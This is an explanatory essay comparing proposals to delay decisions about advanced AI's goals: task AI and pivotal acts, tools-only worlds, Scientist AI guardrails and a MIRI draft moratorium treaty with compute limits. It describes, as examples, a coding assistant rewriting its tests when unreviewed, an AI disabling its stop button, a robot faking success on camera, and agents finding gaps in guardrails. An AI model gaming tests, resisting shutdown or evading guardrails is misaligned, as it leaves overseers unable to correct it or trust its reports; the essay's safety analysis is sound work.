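# Ways to buy time before deciding what advanced AI should pursue: a comparison

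## Why wait before deciding what AI should pursue

A holding arrangement is an interim state of the world meant to prevent irreversible outcomes while people decide what advanced AI should ultimately pursue. Proposed versions include powerful AI that does only narrow tasks, an international moratorium, slow development under international control of computing power (as in Plan A, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project), short delays by the leading companies, and a long period of deliberation with AI's help. Engineers and governments would have to do very different things under each proposal, but all of them respond to the same problem.

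Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Such a system could do research, run institutions and plan military campaigns faster than people could follow, so a great deal would depend on its goal. If a government told it to make citizens' lives go as well as possible, it would need a working answer to what "well" means. It would have to decide whether to give people what they want now or what they would want after years of thought, and whether animals and people not yet born count. Philosophers have argued over such questions for centuries without settling them.

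Most political mistakes are eventually reversed, but a mistake about what advanced AI should pursue might last. An AI with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, since a corrected version would stop pursuing that goal. An AI that did exactly what its owners asked could also make their opinions permanent. This is usually called lock-in, a state in which values or institutions are so entrenched that later people cannot change them. If the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago, slavery would still be lawful. People find this danger harder to see in their own values than in those of the past. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill observes that writers since Plato have described ideal societies that now look dystopian, and that each generation felt sure of its own picture. He expects any utopia designed today to fare no better.

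Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. It could fail if, for example, a company that wants working software trains a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever its software passes a set of tests. The assistant may learn to rewrite the tests instead, and if it does so only when no one reviews its changes, the company may not find out for a while. Choosing a bad goal is a separate failure, because a perfectly aligned AI would carry out a bad goal faithfully. Full alignment is a much higher standard, meaning alignment good enough to let a superintelligence act on humanity's values without later correction.

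### Catastrophe first, ultimate aims later

The two-step answer is to first make sure that nobody causes a catastrophe with AI, then settle its ultimate aims without a deadline. The idea comes partly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment research group. In 2004 he described an ultimate aim for AI called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had longer to grow up together. He does not think anyone should attempt this with the first powerful AI. Instead, he thinks people should first build a task AI, which does finite jobs and has no open-ended goals, and use it to stop anyone from destroying the world with a less careful system.

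Part of Yudkowsky's reasoning is that developers have to train an AI while it is still weak enough to be safe, using the kinds of choice that people face now. They would then have to trust what it had learned about human wishes once it was far more capable and could present options that nobody had considered. Developers can't measure what people want directly, and a clever enough system can fool the people who grade its answers. He thinks it would be much easier, though not necessarily easy, to train corrigibility, which is an AI's disposition to let people correct, retrain or shut it down. If a warehouse manager realises mid-job that she gave the wrong instructions, a corrigible AI stops when she presses the stop button. An AI without that disposition might disable the button, because stopping would leave the job undone. Corrigibility matters to anyone who wants to wait because people could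 keep changing the AI's aims after switching it on.

Once several groups know how to build very powerful AI, a group that refuses any interim step has perhaps months, perhaps a few years, to get humanity's wishes right before somebody else builds something dangerous. Rushing this also seems riskier than rushing a limited task. Suppose developers get human wishes 95 per cent right. The result might be close to the best possible if the AI is off by 5 per cent everywhere, but it could be much worse if the AI is accurate in most situations and wildly wrong in a few, because an AI that searches for the outcome it rates highest will tend to choose one it has overrated. An AI that only has to build one machine and then stop has fewer chances to make this mistake.

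Some people dispute that the limited job is easier. "What this agent wants" may have a short mathematical definition. An instruction to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects looks more modest, but most of its content is in the phrase "undesirable side effects". An AI that can tell which side effects are undesirable already knows a good deal about human values, so the first step may include much of the second. This is a serious objection, and the case for doing the limited job first does not fully answer it. But time is still a reason to start with limited AI. Even if limited AI were harder in principle, working out humanity's extrapolated wishes within a year or two of the first very powerful system still looks unrealistic. With decades of warning, the case for building a limited AI first would be a good deal weaker.

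The philosopher Toby Ord also puts safety before deciding what to pursue, because of moral uncertainty. He and MacAskill have promoted the long reflection, which Forethought describes as a stable state in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what a good life and a flourishing society would be. Safety has to come first because a catastrophe would end the debate. MacAskill's newer and more general idea, viatopia, is an intermediate society that is on course for a near-best future but doesn't yet know what that future is. He compares it to a teenager who has no career in mind but can tell that an education will keep options open. He argues against forgetting the big picture and fixing urgent problems one at a time, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once. Somebody would still have to choose, for instance, between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing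 it down to gain wisdom and security.

Waiting also has a political advantage. If the company or government with the first very powerful system immediately decided what the future should contain, it would be deciding for everybody. By only stabilising the situation at first, it could leave that question to a wider and slower process. But it might not hand the question over, because an AI that follows commands would tempt its operators to use it for their own ends for as long as they controlled it. Other governments would also want to get hold of it. The two-step strategy therefore reduces the risk from an AI with the wrong values partly by accepting more risk from the people in charge of the AI.

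Buying time also requires some way to hold AI development back. Most proposals rely on limiting compute, the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, and an installation of that size is hard to hide. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that give the same capability for less compute, is much harder to see. It makes a cap on compute alone less restrictive over time. If better methods halved the compute needed every year (an invented rate, for illustration), then after three years a developer could stay under a fixed cap and still train an AI that would once have taken eight times as much compute.

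### How much time there is

The urgency in late 2026 comes largely from one series of measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Between 2019 and early 2025, they doubled about every seven months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. If governments needed three years to negotiate a holding arrangement and the trend lasted that long, AI could handle tasks about a thousand times longer than it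 can today by the time the arrangement began.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how these figures are calculated. Testers time human professionals on each task, fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time, and find the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. The horizon therefore measures difficulty. A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 27 hours, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks near that length and failed every time on another third. The professionals were skilled but new to each project, and the tasks had clear answers that a computer could check, which is not true of most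 jobs.

The trend looks more reliable than any single horizon estimate, at least on tasks of this kind. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

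Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend does not carry over to ordinary work. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their internal work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

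Evidence from a third company suggests the opposite. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main result was that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

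Both findings could be true. A model that can be trusted only with short pieces of messy work may still speed up a laboratory that gives it thousands of them. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt forecasts that simply extend the benchmark curve, but a weaker reason to put off planning, because governments reach agreements slowly.

### What each kind of success relies on

In 2019 Wei Dai, a programmer known for an early design for digital money, noticed that researchers who said they wanted "safe" AI often had different good outcomes in mind. He collected five of these "success stories" and graded each by what it would rely on. The table shows his main grades.

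| Success story | What the AI does | Difficulty of the safety problem | Reliance on human safety | Lead needed over other AIs | Strong global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Takes over the world and optimises it for some specification of human values | Very high | Low | High | No |
| Pivotal Tool | Performs one limited but decisive act, then waits for instructions | Medium | High | High | No |
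| Corrigible Contender | Serves its users' short-term preferences and competes with other AIs | High | High | None | No |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Provides limited benefits, such as cures, while world powers restrict AI and safety research continues | Low | Medium | None | Yes |
| Research Assistant | Helps a leading project widen its lead | Low | Medium | Low | No |

None of the five stories is easy in every respect. The Sovereign Singleton involves no waiting. It requires little of people once it is running, but its builders would have to solve the hardest version of the safety problem beforehand. The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver is the closest to a holding arrangement. Its engineering is comparatively easy, but the world's powers have to cooperate. Dai credited that story to another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, who thought cooperation might matter less if the limited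 AI could compete with less careful rivals. Dai also graded whether each story still works when safety measures make the AI weaker. The Corrigible Contender does not, because that AI has to keep up with its competitors.

"Human safety" is the least familiar of these headings. Dai worried that people can fail even when the AI does what they ask. It might give them power faster than their moral sense could adapt, or, while sincerely trying to help, produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. One critic thought the Pivotal Tool should score low for reliance on human safety, since its developers would presumably be careful people who would use it only once, to end such dangers. Dai answered that a plan that works only if its operators are careful does rely on them. He seems to be right, because how much a plan depends on its operators is a separate question from how likely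 they are to fail. The grades are still Dai's own estimates, and he invited readers to dispute them.

Dai's way of sorting also suits holding arrangements, with some additions for the fact that they are temporary. Four questions cover most of what matters:

1. What does it stop? An agreement that restrains well-known companies may do nothing about a covert project, a secret effort to advance AI in breach of the agreement.
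2. What does it need in order to work? This takes in most of Dai's headings: how much alignment, how much cooperation between governments, how large a lead.
3. What would break it? Algorithmic progress could, and so could a change of government or an operator who misuses the AI.
4. How does it end? Dai's table has no column for this. A holding arrangement needs an exit condition, which says what must be true before the waiting stops and who must agree that it is true. Without one, people could slide into the lock-in they had hoped to avoid, or restart the race because they had grown tired of waiting.

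## Keeping AI to narrow tasks

People mean two things by keeping AI narrow. Some want one group to build a very powerful AI and give it the single limited job of stopping anyone else from building a dangerous one. This plan depends on engineers keeping a dangerous machine under control. Others want the whole world to use AI only as a tool and not build general agents, which are systems that pursue goals on their own across many kinds of work. That depends on governments stopping companies from selling something customers want.

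### One powerful AI with one job

The most detailed version of the single-job plan is Yudkowsky's task AI, which he described mostly on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can work in most fields) that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, and calls an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own a sovereign.

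A genie should be easier to build safely. It can ask its users what they meant, at least when it notices that an order is ambiguous. Its builders can limit its abilities to what the job requires. Explaining "cure cancer without killing the patients" is also a smaller task than explaining everything people value. Even so, the article describes the improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

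It is hard to give an AI a job that ends. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full at one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. A few buckets should be enough to score 1, but the broomstick can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera or its memory might be faulty. If it is 99.9 per cent sure, and another bucket would make it 99.91 per cent sure, fetching that bucket raises its expected score from 0.999 to 0.9991. The next bucket raises it a little more, so a broomstick that maximises its expected score will carry on until it has used everything it can reach.

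One fix is to have the broomstick accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. It can then carry out such a plan and stop, because extra effort no longer counts as an improvement. But the rule doesn't require restraint, since flooding the workshop also scores above 0.95, as does building a second machine that maximises. The same limit would also have to apply throughout the AI, because even a routine that improves memory use "as far as possible" has no natural stopping point.

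Engineers would therefore need other safeguards. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* discusses several of them using the example of an AI whose only job is to paint every car on Earth pink.

A low-impact AI avoids large changes to the world in general, so nobody has to list all the bad ones. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a definition strong enough to keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal was dangerous. Under a poor definition, an AI trying to minimise change might freeze everything within reach, or alter people's brains so that nobody noticed the cars it had painted pink. Low impact also matters for an abort button, because if the AI had already released paint-spraying nanomachines, switching off only the AI would leave them running.

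Mild optimisation means that the AI stops trying once it has done the job well enough. A low-impact AI might not stop, because it could keep working to remove ever smaller side effects. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a partial answer called a quantiliser. It starts from the range of things an ordinary person might do, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent. No action can then be more than a hundred times as likely as it would be for that person. If the person would cause a disaster once in a million times, the quantiliser would do so at most once in ten thousand.

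Conservatism means drawing the boundary of a concept tightly. An AI that has seen twenty good burritos should cook another much like them, not produce a strange object that happens to fit its definition of a burrito. A comment on Arbital's page relays a small, real example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team trained a robot to recognise a block in a slot and then to reproduce that result. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. The team seems to have fixed this by adding data on the robot's joint positions, but nobody should expect such an easy fix when the AI is more capable than the people checking it.

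Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, doubted that engineers should design each of these restraints by hand. In his exchanges with Yudkowsky on Arbital, he argued that an AI could learn most of them from what people approve of and object to. He also thought a genie would become impractical, because people would have to take part in every medium- and long-term decision and need other genies to help them decide. He preferred an AI that usually predicts what its users would say and only sometimes asks them. Yudkowsky replied that predicting people reliably is probably much harder than making a burrito with few side effects. Christiano's objection that genies are impractical would be decisive against one that ran an economy, but it has less force against one that does a single job and stops, which is all a holding arrangement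 requires.

### What job would be big enough

Yudkowsky calls a sufficient job a pivotal act, an action that drastically improves humanity's long-run chances. He keeps the definition strict because he expects people to stretch it to cover whatever they were already doing. An AI that prevented road deaths would do a great deal of good, but it wouldn't count because other developers would go on building more powerful systems.

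His stock example is using self-replicating nanomachines to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He uses it to indicate how much power the job would take, not to recommend it. He has said that the act he actually has in mind would be easier to align but is also politically unacceptable.

A gentler example involves uploading, which means scanning a human brain and running it as a computer simulation. Suppose a genie is very good at engineering, but its builders have barred it from modelling human minds in detail. It builds the scanners and computers needed to upload about fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal. In one calendar year, each researcher lives through 10,000 years, giving the group 500,000 researcher-years. Even if a rival were only three months behind, each researcher would have 2,500 years before the rival caught up.

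Alignment would still be unsolved at the start, and the fifty might never solve it. They would also experience a hundred-day training run as about 2,700 years, so they would have to rely on theory and very small experiments. Uploading does nothing by itself to stop the rival. It counts as pivotal because it would give people who had been racing everyone else almost unlimited time to check their work.

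*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a proposal by the researcher known as davidad, presents uploading as a third option besides slowing AI or making alignment researchers more productive. One attraction is that a copy of a person might be easier to trust than a language model trained to do the same research. But critics point out that AI would probably already have passed human ability by the time anyone could upload a person. The AI's builders would then need to have solved much of the alignment problem before uploading could give them extra time.

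### Too weak to help, or too strong to be safe

In a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argued that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act. By weak he means "passively safe", or unable to do much harm even if its aims are wrong. Having such an AI wouldn't prevent a competitor from ending the world six months later. He expects that about two years after the leading developer could destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to do so too, and that somebody has to stop them. He reasons that people can't do this unaided, because the other developers don't want to stop and are about equally strong. The AI must therefore do things that people couldn't do or even work out for themselves, against opposition, all over the world. An AI with those abilities could also kill everyone, so its safety would depend entirely on its alignment. He compares it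 to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively keep it stable.

The quantiliser shows the same dilemma in numbers. Very few of the actions an ordinary person might take would halt AI development worldwide. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a billion would. To have a good chance of choosing such an action, the quantiliser would have to pick from about the top billionth of actions. Its guarantee would then be useless, because it would allow a disaster to be a billion times as likely as if the person had acted.

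Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* presents the dilemma as an open challenge to name a task that a limited AI could do and that would make great progress. One candidate is a machine that outputs only computer-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance. Such a machine would be about as safe as a powerful AI could be, but nobody has found a theorem whose proof would stop a rival company.

The most doubtful step is the claim that people can't already do the job themselves. Governments have the power to close data centres. They may not have used it to stop AI development because they aren't convinced they should or don't trust each other, and a fairly weak AI might help with either problem. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of help would be far too slow, so his argument depends on a judgement about politics as well as about AI.

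### Attempts to escape the dilemma

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, suggested to Yudkowsky in a 2021 conversation, published as a transcript, that an AI might be extremely capable in one field and harmless in the rest. Ngo argued that evolution shaped people to survive and compete, and only incidentally to do science. Developers could train an AI on science alone, so it might reach Einstein's level there without becoming nearly as good at seizing power. Yudkowsky granted that there was some truth in this, but replied that people underestimate how much the two abilities share. He said that no one can train a system to drive red cars superbly and leave it unable to drive blue ones. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* had similarly argued in 2017 that a general AI has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so engineers can't set the two at different levels.

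Events since then have partly supported each of them. AI has made the dramatic progress in mathematics that Ngo asked about, and no system has tried to take over the world as a result. But the leading systems are general models that also write software and do office work, so the abilities did arrive together. Progress in mathematics also hasn't stopped anyone from building more powerful AI, which is the part of the dilemma that domain limits were supposed to solve.

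Ngo also suggested that the pivotal act could be alignment research. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than designing nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expects AI to speed up alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, partly because checking an idea is usually much easier than having it. He rejects the search for a single decisive act and argues that aligned AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as doing better research, convincingly demonstrating what unaligned AI can do, and using opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow. This could plausibly lower the risk, but it is less clearly a way to buy time, since everyone would keep building AI.

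Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepts that a pivotal act would take dangerous power and concludes that no single group should attempt one. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) proposes spreading the work across many institutions. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which much better computer security protects the internet and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed different parts. He admits that coordinating so many groups would be difficult, but the change would come in pieces and frighten fewer people. A company known to be planning an attack on its rivals' chips would give them a strong reason to hurry, and it would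 have to hire staff willing to break into other people's property.

Yudkowsky answered that the immune system sounded mild only because Critch had described it vaguely, and that somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. Another commenter asked what would happen if a system based in the United States detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. Both comments show that Critch's example involves a good deal of force, but not that force under rules many governments have accepted is as bad as force used by one company. Still, his example is closer to an international agreement than to a task AI, and it would need the same diplomacy as an agreement.

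### One group deciding for everyone

Even if the technical problems were solved and one laboratory could safely perform its act, it would be forcing a decision on eight billion people who had no say in it. Christiano objects that the power needed to restrict the world's computers would also be enough to dictate a new world order. Other governments would be right to see that power as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. He considers ordinary political persuasion more promising, even though a policy change this large would be historically unusual.

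Defenders of pivotal acts reply that a competent international body would be a much better choice but none exists, so whoever has the AI should end the emergency and decide nothing else. But whoever controls an obedient AI may be tempted to misuse it, which Arbital lists as the obvious disadvantage of this design. The makers of a sovereign AI face that temptation mainly while they are still building it. The single-job plan would be easier to defend if a group of governments controlled the AI jointly, but they would have to agree on what to tell it to do.

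The act might not buy much time even if everything went well. Cederborg (2024), in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, imagines a team whose members have enhanced their own intelligence in successive rounds. Their limited AI uploads them and removes every outside threat. The members of the latest round then realise that the enhancement has changed their values. The rest of the team can vote to exclude them if it finds out. These members are the most persuasive people in the group, and their best chance of influencing the future is to persuade everyone to launch a sovereign AI soon, before anyone has properly examined its goal.

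Cederborg's second scenario involves only ordinary politics. An electorate controls the limited AI, and a two-thirds majority can launch a sovereign. The majority in favour of one particular design is shrinking every year. Its members will lose their chance for good if they wait, so they have a reason to launch before the analysis is finished. Cederborg notes that one published version of coherent extrapolated volition gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and that the flaw went unnoticed for years. Removing outside rivals would not remove this kind of time pressure. A rule that no one could launch anything for fifty years would help, provided the people in charge could not repeal it.

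### A world that uses only tools

The tools-only plan needs no decisive act and no one in sole charge. Its best-known technical description is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Eric Drexler, an engineer famous for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler's model, which he called comprehensive AI services, starts from the way people already develop technology, by dividing the work into tasks. AI can take over these tasks one at a time, including designing better AI. Progress could then become very fast without any single system that improves itself or has long-term goals.

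A city planning a hospital might use one service to compare sites, another to draft the building, another to look for fire hazards and a fourth to predict what residents would object to. Each would have a budget, a deadline and a result to hand over, and the council would choose between the designs. Together, the services could do almost anything people might want from a superintelligence. A task AI differs mainly in having all of its general ability inside one system, which is why it needs all those safeguards. Drexler knew that somebody could still build a dangerous agent, but he thought a world that already had superhuman security services could withstand one.

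Drexler was partly making a forecast, and it has been only partly borne out. As he expected, AI now does much of the work of developing AI. But companies mostly use a few general models for this rather than many specialised ones, and they have worked hard to turn those models into agents.

Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, thinks governments would have to enforce a tools-only world. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he warns against combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very capable, but it works in one field and takes no actions. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on the road. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject is general and intelligent, but it responds only when asked. Aguirre thinks people can manage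 systems like these. A system with all three properties could replace people in most roles, and could act against them if its aims were wrong. He wants the law to keep developers from building one, through limits on compute and legal liability that increases as a system combines more of the three properties.

A third proposal is to make the tool itself much more powerful without making it an agent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues describe such a design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would produce theories that might explain the available data, with a probability for each. Another would use those theories to answer questions. For example, it might estimate a 4 per cent chance that a new drug damages the kidneys. Its developers would train it to explain observations, not to please anyone or bring anything about,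 so it would have no reason to slant its answer.

Bengio and his colleagues want to use such a system for research, including alignment research, and as a guardrail for agents. For example, an agent managing a company's servers might propose deleting some old backups. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this causes serious harm, and would block the deletion if the probability were above a limit people had set. This could make agents safer, but people would still be using agents. It would also require very accurate estimates. A guardrail that missed one harmful action in ten thousand would let through about a hundred in a million attempts, and an agent clever enough to find the gaps could get harmful actions through far more often.

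### Whether tools stay tools

A short program can turn a good tool into an agent. Suppose a shopkeeper has a system that only answers questions. She writes a program that asks it which step would do most to raise her sales, carries out that step, reports the result and asks again. The system has no goal of its own, but the two together pursue higher sales for as long as the program runs. Drexler's services could be connected in a similar way, with one making plans and others carrying them out. Even without such a program, people might carry out the system's answers themselves. Yudkowsky made this point to Ngo, saying that every output of an AI has effects in the world, even if its makers describe the work as purely intellectual.

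Customers also have good reasons to want the loop. If a job has forty steps and a person spends five minutes approving each one, the approvals take more than three hours. A competitor who skips them can offer the same work faster and more cheaply. Christiano's worry about genies that constantly need human decisions applies much more strongly here than to a single job, because in a tools-only world people would have to make those decisions everywhere and indefinitely. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents also tend to be better at thinking, since a system that can choose what to read, compute or test next will usually learn more than one that can't. If so, even a company that wanted only an excellent research tool would be drawn towards building an agent.

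AI companies already sell general agents that can browse the web, write software and act through a customer's accounts. In 2019 a government could have hoped to keep such agents off the market, but it would now have to take them away from the people who use them and from companies that have organised work around them.

Voluntary restraint therefore looks hopeless, and a tools-only world would need an enforced ban on general agents. A ban on selling them would be the simplest, because regulators can find large companies, and anyone who sells an agent to the public needs servers and a payment system. But it wouldn't cover the agents that AI companies use internally to write code and run experiments, which are probably more dangerous because they speed up the development of their successors.

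Banning the use of agents as well would cover them, but inspectors would have to determine what a model was doing inside a private data centre. They would also need a workable definition of an agent. A customer-service program that can issue refunds has some autonomy, and a lawful chatbot becomes an agent once someone adds the shopkeeper's few lines of code. Nobody can keep code that short out of circulation. Regulators would do better to control the general models that make the code powerful, and the compute that developers need to train and run those models. The ban would then restrict the most capable chatbots too, which would bring it close to a halt on all frontier training.

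## An international moratorium

A moratorium is a binding halt on advancing AI beyond a set level, with a distant end date or none. It applies to every kind of frontier model, so nobody has to decide which programs count as agents. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement did not specify how governments would enforce the ban. A month later, MIRI's technical governance team published a detailed answer in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with numerical limits, deadlines and penalties.

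### Why stop altogether

Engineers build a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, not by writing its behaviour line by line. Afterwards, nobody can say with certainty why the system made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues point out that companies have not managed to stop their current models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, which ought to be far easier than aligning a superintelligence. They add that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

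Unlike the other ways to buy time, a moratorium needs no aligned AI to begin. It relies on inspectors, customs officers and intelligence agencies, whereas Yudkowsky's plan relies on a task AI. A moratorium can also work even if its supporters are wrong about how hard alignment is, because governments can in principle keep the halt in place until the problem is solved, even if that takes forty years. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher contrasted this with plans for American companies to race ahead of China, which leave perhaps a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

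A short pause might be enough if AI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. The plan faces the same dilemma as a pivotal act, and people would also need good reason to believe that the AI was trying to help.

A halt also requires governments to agree on whether a training run used more than a certain number of operations, which is much easier than agreeing on whether a model is dangerous. Governments could instead let companies keep training and step in when a model looked dangerous, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developers train it. A company that had spent billions on a model would dispute any ambiguous test result, and officials from rival countries would have to settle the dispute. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they propose limiting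 compute because inspectors can count it in advance.

The case for a halt lasting decades depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. Someone who expects five years of careful work to be enough has little reason to accept the drawbacks of a much longer halt.

### How the draft agreement would work

The United States and China would form an executive council, and both would have to agree to any new decision. They would have this power because most frontier development happens in those two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might buy a couple of years. Other countries would join as ordinary members. A technical body would coordinate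 inspections and keep the rules up to date. Its director could change a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A developer who wanted to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to show inspectors the code and the data. American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the data centre, would then have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Anyone could train with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, since otherwise a developer could keep improving a powerful old model.

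These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model, four times what the treaty would allow, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit below these models to leave a margin for better methods, and developers have since used up some of that margin. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which is the estimate they use, a developer who trained up to the limit at the end of 2026 could probably train a better model than R1.

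Inspectors can't enforce a cap on operations if they don't know where the chips are, so the draft bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly groups of chips could reach the two limits and how soon authorities could register the chips.

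| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The last column does not quite match the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to declare every group larger than 16. The delay matters little for the smallest groups because they are slow. A hidden group of 300 would be more serious, since it could reach 10^24 in about 39 days.

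Authorities would find the largest data centres by satellite and by their electricity use, and smaller ones through sales records, compulsory reporting, inspections and informers. They would still miss some chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The AI Futures Project, whose Plan A also requires locating these chips, estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). That would leave 15,000 missing out of every million, and the table shows how fast 10,000 chips can work if someone gathers them in one place.

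New chips are easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site and then check what its owner did with it. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a company restricted to slow cables could serve its customers but not train large models. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

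### Punishing violators

Governments would respond to a violation with diplomacy, trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. If those failed, or if there were no time for them, any member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would promise in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as an act of aggression. A country could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

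A weakness of the draft is that China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a surprise visit to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but the council must approve each one unanimously, and at first these two countries are its only members. Scher and colleagues expect each country to rely on its own spies and satellites as well, and the draft doesn't require the council's consent before a member strikes. A serious dispute between the two could therefore go straight from suspicion to a threat against a nuclear-armed state. Inspections that neither government could veto would be safer, if both would agree to them.

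### What would remain legal, and what it would cost

People could keep using existing chatbots and other AI services, which would run on monitored chips. Companies could build AI for specific purposes such as self-driving cars, medical diagnosis or drug discovery, and the technical body could let some of these projects exceed the training limits. A university laboratory with two H100s could train small models without reporting it. Chip factories could stay open, although the council could cap their yearly output to prevent any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the moratorium.

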